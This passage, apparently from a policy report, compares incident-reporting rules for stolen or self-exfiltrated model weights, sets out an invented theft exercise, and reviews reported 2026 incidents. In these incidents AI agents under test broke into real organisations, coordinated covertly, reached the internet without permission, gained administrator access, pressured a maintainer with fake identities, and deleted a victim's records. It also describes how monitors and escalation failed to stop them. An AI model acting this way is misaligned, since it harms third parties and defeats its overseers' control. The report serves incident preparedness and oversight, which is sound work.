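| EU code of practice | Yes, including a theft that is only reasonably likely | When the company becomes aware that its model is involved | 5 days |
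| California's SB 53 | Not normally | When the company discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not normally | When the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| Both state laws, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not normally | When the company discovers that a critical safety incident poses this risk | 24 hours |

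The European rule, in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice, lists the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach, which covers both theft by a person and a model that copies itself. A company that suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood" has to report it without waiting for proof. The code gives no probability for this. It also defers to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which concerns harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights, so a lawyer might argue that a theft without such harm doesn't qualify. That argument would be risky for a company that has signed the code, because the code lists this event explicitly.

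The first European report can be incomplete. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response and any action the company recommends to officials. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a company must report what it knows and record what is missing. An analysis of the root cause can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code's definition of "resolved" requires the company to repair the harm only "if possible". Since nobody can recover every copy of the weights, a company could close the case while the stolen model was still in use.

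AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both count a theft as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, because a theft does not qualify until someone has been hurt. Read literally, both laws let a company stay silent about a thief who is preparing a deadly attack. A court might read them more broadly, and neither law stops the company from calling the police.

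Both laws also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Weights may be worth that much, but the loss has to result from a model giving expert help with a weapon, committing certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An ordinary theft by a person wouldn't qualify, but a theft by an AI agent acting alone might, because theft is one of the listed acts. Lawyers could still dispute whether copying a file causes its owner to lose property.

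An earlier version of New York's bill covered the theft or escape of weights if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the narrower final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

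A company could meet every reporting deadline and still fail to tell the people best placed to help. The European report goes to the EU's AI Office, and sometimes to national authorities. California's report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's goes to a new office in the New York Department of Financial Services. None of these bodies investigates foreign spies, so the company has to call the FBI on its own initiative.

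### Setting up the exercise

The invented exercise below takes place in February 2027, when all three sets of rules apply. The company is an American developer that has signed the European code and sells its models in New York. It has not yet released its newest model, Alder.

Six people play: the chief executive, the security engineer on call, the head of security, the general counsel (the company's chief lawyer), the head of policy and the head of communications. The chief executive should attend in person, since a deputy has less at stake and might make bolder decisions. The exercise takes half a day and has two turns. In the scenario, the first turn covers four days and the second begins ten days later.

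Planners could set three objectives. Within ten minutes of the first inject, the players name the person who can disconnect the research network. By the end of the second inject, the general counsel has written down when the EU reporting period started and why. By the end of the first turn, the group has drafted a one-page report to the AI Office that separates what the company knows from what it suspects.

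| Time | Inject | Main decision | Who decides | Reporting clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 02:10 | Data has left for an unknown address | Whether to disconnect the research network | Security engineer on call | Probably none yet |
| Tuesday 2 February, 14:00 | Nobody can tell what left | Whether to treat it as a theft | Chief executive; the general counsel decides when the clock started | EU report due on Sunday 7 February |
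| Wednesday 3 February, 10:00 | The transfer used an engineer's account | Whether to confront the engineer | General counsel, with the head of security | EU: four days left |
| Thursday 4 February, 16:00 | An intelligence official asks for silence | What to tell her, and whether to agree | Chief executive | EU: three days left |
| Friday 5 February, 18:30 | A reporter has the story | What to say in public | Chief executive, after legal and security checks | EU: two days left |
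| Monday 15 February, 09:00 | Alder appears online | Whom to warn first | Chief executive | EU update due by 7 March if the company first reported on 7 February; state clocks not running |

The company's incident response plan should already assign these powers. If it assigns them differently, the planners should change the table to match. If it doesn't assign them at all, that gap is the exercise's first finding.

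The planners should also write a version in which the transfer turns out to be a misdirected backup. Staff who rehearse only real thefts may learn to treat every alert as a theft and never see the harm that responding to a false alarm can do.

### The first day

The first inject is an automated alert that a large volume of data has left the storage area that holds Alder's weights and other data. The engineer on call doesn't know whether the alert is genuine or whether more data is about to leave. Disconnecting the research network would prevent further transfers, but it would also halt a training run that costs $2 million a day.

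In a good answer, the engineer disconnects the network on her own authority. She preserves the machines and their logs, starts a written timeline and calls the head of security. She avoids the company's chat system because an intruder may be reading it, which matches CISA's advice after Cyber Storm IX. Losing a day of training is minor compared with losing the model, so she should not have to wake an executive for permission.

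One poor answer is to leave the alert for the morning shift. Another is to wipe and rebuild the affected machines. This could destroy the only evidence of what the company has lost, though it would look decisive to an anxious executive.

By 14:00 investigators have confirmed the transfer but not its contents. Its size is consistent with either a complete copy of Alder's weights or several weeks of test records. The head of security estimates a 40% chance that the weights were taken. The company has deleted its older logs, so nobody can tell whether this was the first such transfer.

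The players should now prepare as if the thief has the weights, and include the 40% figure whenever they pass the news on. They also need to ask the research staff what Alder could do for someone who removed its safeguards. The company may not know, because Alder is unreleased and staff have not finished testing it. Early results would still help the players decide whether to warn software makers or suppliers of synthetic DNA first.

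The general counsel has to decide whether 40% is a "reasonable likelihood". A cautious lawyer would say yes and start the reporting period at 14:00 on Tuesday, which makes the report due on Sunday. A lawyer who waited for proof would start it only when Alder appeared online on 15 February, which makes the report due on 20 February. Waiting gives investigators 13 more days of secrecy, but the company would later have to explain why it thought a 40% chance was too low to report.

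Players answer poorly if they spend an hour arguing about whether to call this an incident. It is worse if the general counsel asks investigators to keep the word "theft" out of their notes. The reporting clock depends on what the company suspects, and an email telling people to avoid the word would be good evidence that it suspected theft.

### The suspect and the telephone call

On Wednesday investigators report that the transfer used the account of a senior engineer, who is due to fly abroad on Saturday. Insider theft is a realistic concern. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted in an American court of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. But someone may have stolen this engineer's password. He also runs several AI agents from the same account, and one of them may have sent the data without his knowledge.

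If an agent took the weights by itself, or deceived the company to avoid its monitoring, the general counsel has to recheck both state laws, because their definitions of a critical safety incident include some conduct of this kind even if no one is injured. The security team therefore needs to save the agents' records before switching the agents off.

A good group calls the FBI before anyone speaks to the engineer. It immediately removes his and several colleagues' access to the weights, so that the change looks like a general precaution. He may still become suspicious, but leaving his access in place would risk a second theft. The investigators also keep looking for an outside intruder. The general counsel asks the FBI what to do about Saturday's flight, since a company can't stop an employee from boarding a plane.

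In a poor answer, the engineer's manager messages him to ask for an explanation. If he is guilty, he has two days to hide the evidence. If he is innocent, the company has accused a senior employee based on a login record, and his colleagues may hesitate to report their own mistakes.

The next day, an official from the NSA calls the head of policy. She says a foreign government may have obtained an American company's model, but will not explain how she knows. She asks whether the company has lost anything and tells it to keep the matter secret for ten days, but the European report is due in three days.

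The head of policy should first confirm the caller's identity by calling back on a number the company already has. The chief executive can then pass on the facts, including the 40% estimate, and mention the European deadline. The company also needs to know whether the ten days of silence are a request or a legal order. The code allows a late report in "exceptional circumstances", a term its glossary does not define. It allows companies to redact information only where other EU law requires it. A request from an American agency doesn't obviously meet either test. A short report to the AI Office that describes the suspected theft and leaves out the call might satisfy both governments. The NSA might accept this if the company explained the problem on Thursday instead of Sunday.

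The players should also avoid naming a culprit, since that judgement shaped the whole response in Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise. An executive who tells the NSA that "it was probably China" may be repeating the agency's own suspicion, which officials could mistake for independent confirmation.

The worst answer the head of policy can give the NSA is that nothing important is missing, because the NSA may then look for the victim elsewhere and lose several days.

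### The story breaks

At 18:30 on Friday a reporter emails the head of communications. The reporter has screenshots from an internal discussion and will report at 20:00 that an employee has stolen the company's most powerful model. The players don't know who gave her the screenshots, what else she has or whether the suspect has heard.

They have 90 minutes. Before they write the statement, the general counsel needs to warn the FBI that the article is coming, because it will end any advantage secrecy has given the investigation. The company should also send the AI Office its report that evening, two days early, so that the regulator doesn't learn of the theft from a newspaper. It should tell the NSA about both the article and the report before they go out.

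A good public statement confirms that the company is investigating a security incident, has restricted access to its systems and has contacted the authorities. It gives a time for the next update. It does not identify the engineer or include guesses about what he took.

Under pressure, executives may prefer to say that the company's models are secure. That would be a poor answer even if the weights turned out to be safe, because on Friday nobody knows whether they are. It could also be illegal. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how it manages that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. In New York the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer could afford the fine, but officials and customers might not believe its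 next statement.

The head of communications should also ask who will speak to staff. Hundreds of employees will read the article at home, and some will discuss it online. A short internal message at 19:45 could ask them to preserve relevant records and send press enquiries to one person.

### The model appears online

The second turn begins on Monday 15 February. An anonymous user has posted files on a file-sharing site and says they are Alder. Thousands of people have already started downloading them.

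A leak of this sort has happened before. According to the security company Snyk, someone with authorised access to Meta's LLaMA model shared its weights online in early 2023, although Meta had intended the model for researchers under strict controls.

The company compares the files with the original and finds a match by noon. The match confirms that the weights left the company, which the players have been unsure of since the first day, but it doesn't identify the thief. The engineer may have published the files, or a foreign government may have used Alder privately for two weeks before somebody leaked its copy.

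Players will probably want the files removed, and the general counsel should ask the site to remove them. This may slow the spread among casual users, but it will not stop anyone determined to find a copy, so a group that spends the day on removal requests is neglecting more useful work. Shutting down the company's other models would be worse, because it would do nothing about Alder.

In a good answer, the chief executive confirms the theft publicly and the company starts calling the people who can reduce the damage. It tells software makers about the flaws Alder found during testing, and sends hospitals and utilities specific advice on what to repair first. It warns other AI developers that attackers could use Alder to look for ways around their safeguards. It also offers trusted security teams access to the original model, so they know what attackers can do with the copy. It shares the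 most detailed information only with those who need it.

The company should have reported the theft to the AI Office more than a week before this point. Neither state law normally requires a report without an injury, even though anyone can download the model.

The facilitator can change that with one last message, which reports that on Wednesday 17 February criminals used Alder to disable a New York hospital's computers, and a patient was injured because treatment came too late. If the company learns this the same day and accepts that the theft led to the injury, its New York report is due on Saturday 20 February. California allows until 4 March, 30 days after the transfer. If other patients are still in danger, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The injury may also count as a separate incident under the European code, which allows 15 days for serious harm to someone's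 health but only two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The players will find it harder to establish that the attackers used Alder than to work out these dates. The company has no record of what a stolen copy does, so it would depend on the hospital's investigators, who may need weeks. Meanwhile, the evaluators should check the notes for when someone first suggested warning hospitals, which the players had 15 days to do.

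## How the real AI incidents of 2026 compare with the rehearsals

The theft of Alder is fictional, but AI companies and governments had to respond to several real incidents in 2026. AI models being tested broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic held back a model that was unusually good at hacking, and the US government forced the company to withdraw two models. These incidents are better evidence than any exercise of how quickly people notice a problem and whom they tell. None is known to have killed anyone, so we can learn little from them about how a cabinet would behave in a catastrophe.

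### Models that broke into real systems

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack mock targets, usually with some safeguards switched off. In 2026 several models attacked real organisations during such tests, in most cases because the test machines had access to the internet. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw in software inside their test environment.

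The OpenAI case became public through its victim, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. It did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to agents in one of OpenAI's own tests, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were tracing the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

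That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, starting on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day, staff had found three cases in which versions of its model Claude had entered real organisations' systems. In August they found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

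The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident, and its *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day it discovered the problem, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

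| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the agents acted | 11 to 13 July, in the main attack on Hugging Face | January in one case, April or later in the others | 25 to 28 July |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security team on 19 July | Staff reading old test records | AISI's security team on 28 July |
| Whom they told | Hugging Face, on 20 July | The first three victims, on 27 July, though Anthropic could reach only two | The National Cyber Security Centre that day, and later GitHub, the site the agents had used |
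| What they shut off | The test, starting within six hours of the alert, and the last known model from the same family on 29 July | All hacking tests, on 23 July | The tests, within an hour, and access to the models later that day |
| When they published | 21 July | 30 July, and 9 September for the fourth case | 4 August |

Meta and Google confirmed similar cases in less detail. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledged on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. These statements give too little detail to judge Meta's response. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by the security firm Irregular. According to the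 Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not have to tell the public. Google confirmed the cases in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them.

Several of these cases were discovered only because somebody else had published. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement. Once it knew what to look for, it found three break-ins in about a day, and the evidence for at least one had been in its files since April. The two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular had also built the tests in which Claude escaped, and Anthropic notified the firm on 27 July, which may explain why Google heard about its own cases a few days later. This is a good argument for publishing at least a short account of an incident or a drill.

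### Warnings without a rule for acting on them

OpenAI could have stopped its agents much earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the same kind of hacking test that later produced the attack, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, repaired the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July incident did not understand why the agents' messages mattered, although colleagues had seen some of those messages in May.

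This supports two findings from the exercises. Officials in the European cabinet exercises lost time because they had no agreed triggers, and companies in Cyber Storm IX struggled to get technical information to the people who needed it. OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI's remedy is more specific than anything the published exercises produced. The company is linking escalation to particular behaviours, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment or coordinating with other agents without permission. It is also deciding who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

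On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters. A rule requiring a pause after 30 minutes would probably have prevented this if staff had classed the alert as severe.

OpenAI took longer to turn everything off. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but six days later it found another one running. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted to shut down selected systems but had no list of them. A developer without a complete list of its running models has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI also accepted a commercial cost. In late August it was still pausing some work and had delayed its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks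 before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Taking the developer's word

The officials who played ministers in the FlowGPT scenario had to rely on the developer's account of its own model. Outsiders were in much the same position in July 2026. In its first account, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). The models had been told they had no internet access, and Anthropic argued that they had therefore mistaken real companies for part of the simulation.

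Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. After closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their task recklessly. It also reported that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account had not mentioned. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

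The two explanations call for different responses. An official who accepted the July version would have told other developers to check their network settings. The September version is also a reason to be careful about giving these models long tasks without supervision. Anthropic corrected its explanation voluntarily and in detail, but almost nobody else could have corrected it, because the company and its contractor held the records.

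AISI's incident gave outsiders some independent evidence. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain their behaviour. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, across 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, across 35 runs. Most of the 17 came from one agent's sustained effort, so these figures do not give a reliable rate. Still, five days after Anthropic's first account, they were a reason to examine the model as well as the test setup. The cabinet players had asked for this kind of independent testing, but they probably did not expect government testers to cause an incident.

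Both companies also invited outside reviewers. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published their own report on the OpenAI case in August. Anthropic gave METR access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Such reviews make a company's account easier to trust, but they depend on the company's invitation.

The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The requests concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents during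 testing. On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure in a letter to Meta. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reporting and the power to investigate. Google's decision to keep quiet about break-ins much like those Anthropic had just disclosed supports Arnold's case, because it suggests that developers have no common threshold for telling the public.

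### Finding out whose agents they were

Attribution was also slow in practice, as the exercises had found. RAND's players did not even know what kind of attacker they faced, whereas Hugging Face recognised within days, from thousands of automated actions, that it was dealing with an AI system. However, it could not trace the system's owner.

The two companies made the connection about nine days after the main attack began, because OpenAI had found stolen credentials in its own investigation and called Hugging Face. A hostile government or a criminal group would not have called, so the case gives little reason to expect that investigators could identify an uncooperative attacker as quickly. The case also did not test the choice between confronting China and cooperating with it, since Hugging Face did not publicly accuse anyone. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but OpenAI's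 account of its initial response does not mention a call to any government agency, which makes it hard to judge how early officials knew.

Hugging Face also had a problem that does not appear in the published findings from RAND's exercises. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Several of RAND's players had argued that defending against AI would require AI. Hugging Face advises having a suitable model vetted and ready beforehand. A company could test the model it plans to use in an afternoon by running old attack records through it.

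### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had faced a different kind of incident in the spring, when it discovered that a new model had a dangerous capability. On 7 April it announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. This resembles the managed access that participants in the Munich exercise had favoured for biological design tools, but there is no evidence that the exercise influenced Anthropic.

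AISI tested the model, so the British government did not have to rely on Anthropic's account of the danger. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Within about a week of the announcement, ministers cited AISI's findings in an open letter to business leaders.

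AISI could check the claim but still needed access to the model, so this is only a partial exception to the finding that governments depend on developers. CISA and the EU were not among the first to get access. In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, officials had to decide whom to tell about a Chinese system, but in April an American company made most of those decisions.

Even good tests did not settle how dangerous Mythos was. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much it helped find them in practice. A government with a numerical threshold would still have had to decide which ability to measure. Attribution was not an issue because there was no attack to trace.

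The restriction gave the selected organisations limited time to repair flaws. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Judging whether those nine weeks helped would require knowing how many serious flaws the organisations repaired and how many of those flaws attackers would otherwise have found.

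Anthropic also tightened its own security that April. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, partly because well-resourced attackers might want to steal a model like Mythos. The company also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. However, Anthropic overlooked model testing, especially by outside contractors. The break-ins happened during that testing and did not require anyone to steal a model.

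### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service cannot easily check every user's nationality.

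In June the government used export controls to get one company's models withdrawn within days, which few people would have predicted from the law. An executive order earlier that month had asked for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a statute. RAND's American players had not known whether the government could order a coordinated shutdown of infrastructure, and the June case showed that it could at least get a single company's models withdrawn.

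Anthropic was not a favoured company, so the order may not contradict the cabinet exercises, in which players worried about acting against a national champion. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that this feud explained the order more than the model did.

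The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests a broader policy. According to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as a sign that the government was not singling out Anthropic. The motive for the June order therefore remains disputed.

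The exercises' finding about unclear thresholds fits this case best. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers cannot tell which test result would trigger the next order or what they would have to do to get it lifted. It is also unclear whether officials had evidence of their own in June or relied on what Anthropic had told them.

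For Anthropic's customers, the government's order was itself the incident, whereas the published scenarios mostly show officials struggling to respond to one. Developers should also rehearse an order that arrives on a Friday afternoon, with little explanation, and covers a model that hospitals and security teams already use. The fallback systems and contract terms that O'Brien and colleagues recommend for a voluntary withdrawal would be just as useful after such an order.

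### A routine test as the source of harm

Exercise designers had imagined criminals, foreign spies, careless laboratories and agents that nobody directed, but no published scenario began with a developer's staff running an ordinary safety test. Somani and colleagues had treated developers' tests as a main source of early warning about loss of control, but in 2026 the tests caused the break-ins. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation came closest, because it opened with signs that a company might have lost control of a model.

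The real events were also much less visible than the invented ones. Robot Insurgency opens with a deadly attack, while most of Anthropic's victims in 2026 did not know anything had happened until the company called. The real agents were easier to stop, too. Staff could end the tests once they understood the problem, so these cases do not meet the stricter definition of loss of control.

Anthropic's own checks had the same gap as the exercises. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never tested how a model would behave in a hacking challenge that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since asked outside testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable and to monitor tests as they run. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. The escape attempt is closer to a drill than a tabletop exercise because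 it checks whether the containment works.

There is little evidence that rehearsals explain the better responses. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. AISI had helped to design the European cabinet exercises, though those were for ministers. In its account of the incident, it described monitoring and staff procedures but did not mention a rehearsal. After the Manchester bombing, clinicians could name decisions that an exercise had changed, but AISI has reported nothing comparable.

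OpenAI has not said whether any of its preparedness exercises covered agents escaping from a test. None of the four parts of its plan for improving its response to misaligned models is an exercise. OpenAI could test the 30-minute rule by sending an engineer a realistic, unannounced alert at three in the morning and seeing whether anyone pauses the run.

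## How tabletop exercises differ from quantitative stress tests

A stress test calculates what a specified shock would do to something measurable. An unannounced alert at three in the morning would show whether one OpenAI engineer pauses a test, but the company would need a stress test to find out how it would cope with 500 alerts on the same night. The best-known stress tests are of banks. The Bank of England also uses the method for cyberattacks, alongside crisis exercises, and plans to include frontier AI in 2027.

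### The arithmetic of a bank stress test

A bank's capital is, roughly, what it owns minus what it owes. Losses come out of capital first, so depositors' money is safe as long as some capital is left. Regulators compare capital with the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky business loan counts for more than a mortgage or a government bond. Under international rules, a bank's best-quality capital must be at least 4.5% of that total.

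Suppose a bank has capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100, both in billions of pounds, so its capital ratio is 12%. The regulator specifies a severe recession. The bank estimates that it would lose 5 on bad loans and earn 1 from its ordinary business:

12 − 5 + 1 = 8

The ratio falls to 8%, which is still above 4.5%, so the bank passes. Estimating the losses is the hard part, because the bank has to predict how many borrowers would default at a given level of unemployment and how much it would recover by selling their houses. The example assumes that risk-weighted assets stay at 100, but borrowers become riskier in a recession. If they rose to 120, the same capital of 8 would give a ratio of 6.7%.

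A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the loss that would cause it. With the same income, the bank reaches the minimum when:

12 − loss + 1 = 4.5

A loss of 8.5 would therefore break the bank. Managers then look for events that could cost that much, such as a recession with loan losses 70% higher than in the regulator's scenario, or a milder recession combined with a huge fraud. They may find a combination nobody had thought to test.

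The Bank of England held its first public stress test of the major British banks together in 2014. In the speech *The future of stress testing*, Benjamin, an executive director of the Bank, explains that the tests helped regulators rebuild banks' capital after the 2008 financial crisis. The Bank has not had to ask a participant for a plan to raise more capital since 2016. In 2020 it used a reverse test to find how much worse the pandemic's economic damage would have to get to drain as much capital as its 2019 scenario had. The tests' results are specific enough to compare banks. For example, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) gives each bank's result and projected losses in annexes.

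### Both methods at the Bank of England

The Bank adapted the method to cyberattacks, where the main damage may be a payment that does not arrive. In its 2022 test scenario, a malicious insider helped an attacker change payees' details at two firms at once to redirect payments, according to Financial Institutions News (2023). Participating firms had to model the effects.

The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* sets out an equivalent of the 4.5% minimum capital ratio, which is that the financial system should be able to make payments by the end of the day they are due. This limit is less reliable than a capital ratio. The test reinforced the Bank's view that rushing to meet the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. For example, a bank that resumed payments in time, but with the attacker's changes still in its records, would send money to thieves.

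In 2024 the Bank tested an attack on the settlement of wholesale transactions, the stage at which financial firms exchange what they owe one another. Firms modelled a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one (A&O Shearman, *PRA thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, 2025). They supplied data and also attended workshops to discuss how they would respond (Mackinnon and Benjamin, *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, 2025). These workshops were close to a tabletop exercise, and the Bank included them in its stress test because the damage depends partly on what firms decide to do.

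The Bank of England studies those decisions more directly in SIMEX, a simulation exercise for the whole financial sector. The Bank's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) describes the exercise of 9 November 2018, in which 29 of the most important firms responded in real time to a worsening cyberattack. The firms took part remotely and met on conference calls, so under FEMA's scheme SIMEX is closer to a functional exercise than to a tabletop. Afterwards, each firm wrote down how it would respond if a very large bank stopped working for a long time.

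When firms in the 2018 exercise could no longer trust their systems, their willingness to suspend services "varied significantly". Suppose one bank stops all payments at the first sign of tampering and another carries on until evening. The first bank's customers cannot pay their suppliers, while the second may pass false payments to everyone else. Analysts who only calculated the damage would have had to assume when firms would suspend services, and would probably have assumed the same time for all. The exercise revealed the disagreement, and the Bank promised industry guidelines on suspending services in a controlled way.

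Some later exercises have been more extreme. In the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024), an infrastructure failure forced the sector to shut down completely and restart. The Bank has also begun to use similar scenarios for exercises and stress tests. Its 2026 cyber stress test, now called the *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, concerns a failed cloud provider, a scenario aligned with that year's SIMEX. The findings are due in summer 2027.

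The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns that increasingly capable AI agents and open-weight models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It cites recent incidents as evidence that agents are difficult to control. The 2027 stress test will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The financial authorities were to rehearse in December 2026 how they would coordinate their responses to several AI incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

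### One misuse incident, tested both ways

A hypothetical case shows how an AI developer could use both tabletop exercises and quantitative stress tests. Criminals have opened thousands of accounts and are using the company's model to find and attack vulnerable computer systems. Automated monitoring flags suspicious accounts, and staff review each alert before closing an account.

The company has 40 reviewers, each of whom handles 4 alerts an hour for 8 hours:

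40 × 4 × 8 = 1,280 alerts a day

In the stress test, monitoring produces 5,000 alerts a day. The backlog grows by 3,720 a day and reaches 11,160 after three days. The company would need 157 reviewers to keep up. The reverse test gives a breaking point of 1,280 alerts a day, above which the backlog grows.

If the company normally receives 1,000 alerts a day, its reviewers have time for only 280 more. After even a single day of 5,000 alerts, they would need 13 or 14 further days to clear the queue. The company can also use this arithmetic to compare ways of handling 5,000 alerts in a day. It could hire 117 more reviewers, or it could improve its monitoring so that three-quarters of the alerts never reach a person, which would leave 1,250, just within capacity.

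However, the calculation treats every alert as equally important. The new filter might remove the one alert about an attack on a hospital, or that alert might be number 4,800 in the queue. The figure of 4 alerts an hour may also be wrong during a crisis, when reviewers are tired and the criminals are trying to look like ordinary customers.

In a tabletop exercise on the same incident, the facilitator asks who may suspend the service, and on what evidence. On the second morning of the scenario, 3,720 alerts await review. A hospital reports that attackers have entered its network and that it suspects the company's model was involved. The head of security believes she can suspend the service. The general counsel believes that only the chief executive can, and the chief executive wants proof that the attackers were customers. That proof is probably among the alerts, which will take days to review.

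The players have found that the plan is flawed because the decision requires evidence that becomes harder to get as the attack grows. They might agree that the head of security can block new accounts whenever the backlog exceeds 1,280, a full day's work. They cannot learn from the discussion whether blocking new accounts would reduce the number of alerts, since the criminals may already have all the accounts they need. The company would have to check its records to find out.

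### How the results differ

| | Stress test | Tabletop exercise |
|---|---|---|
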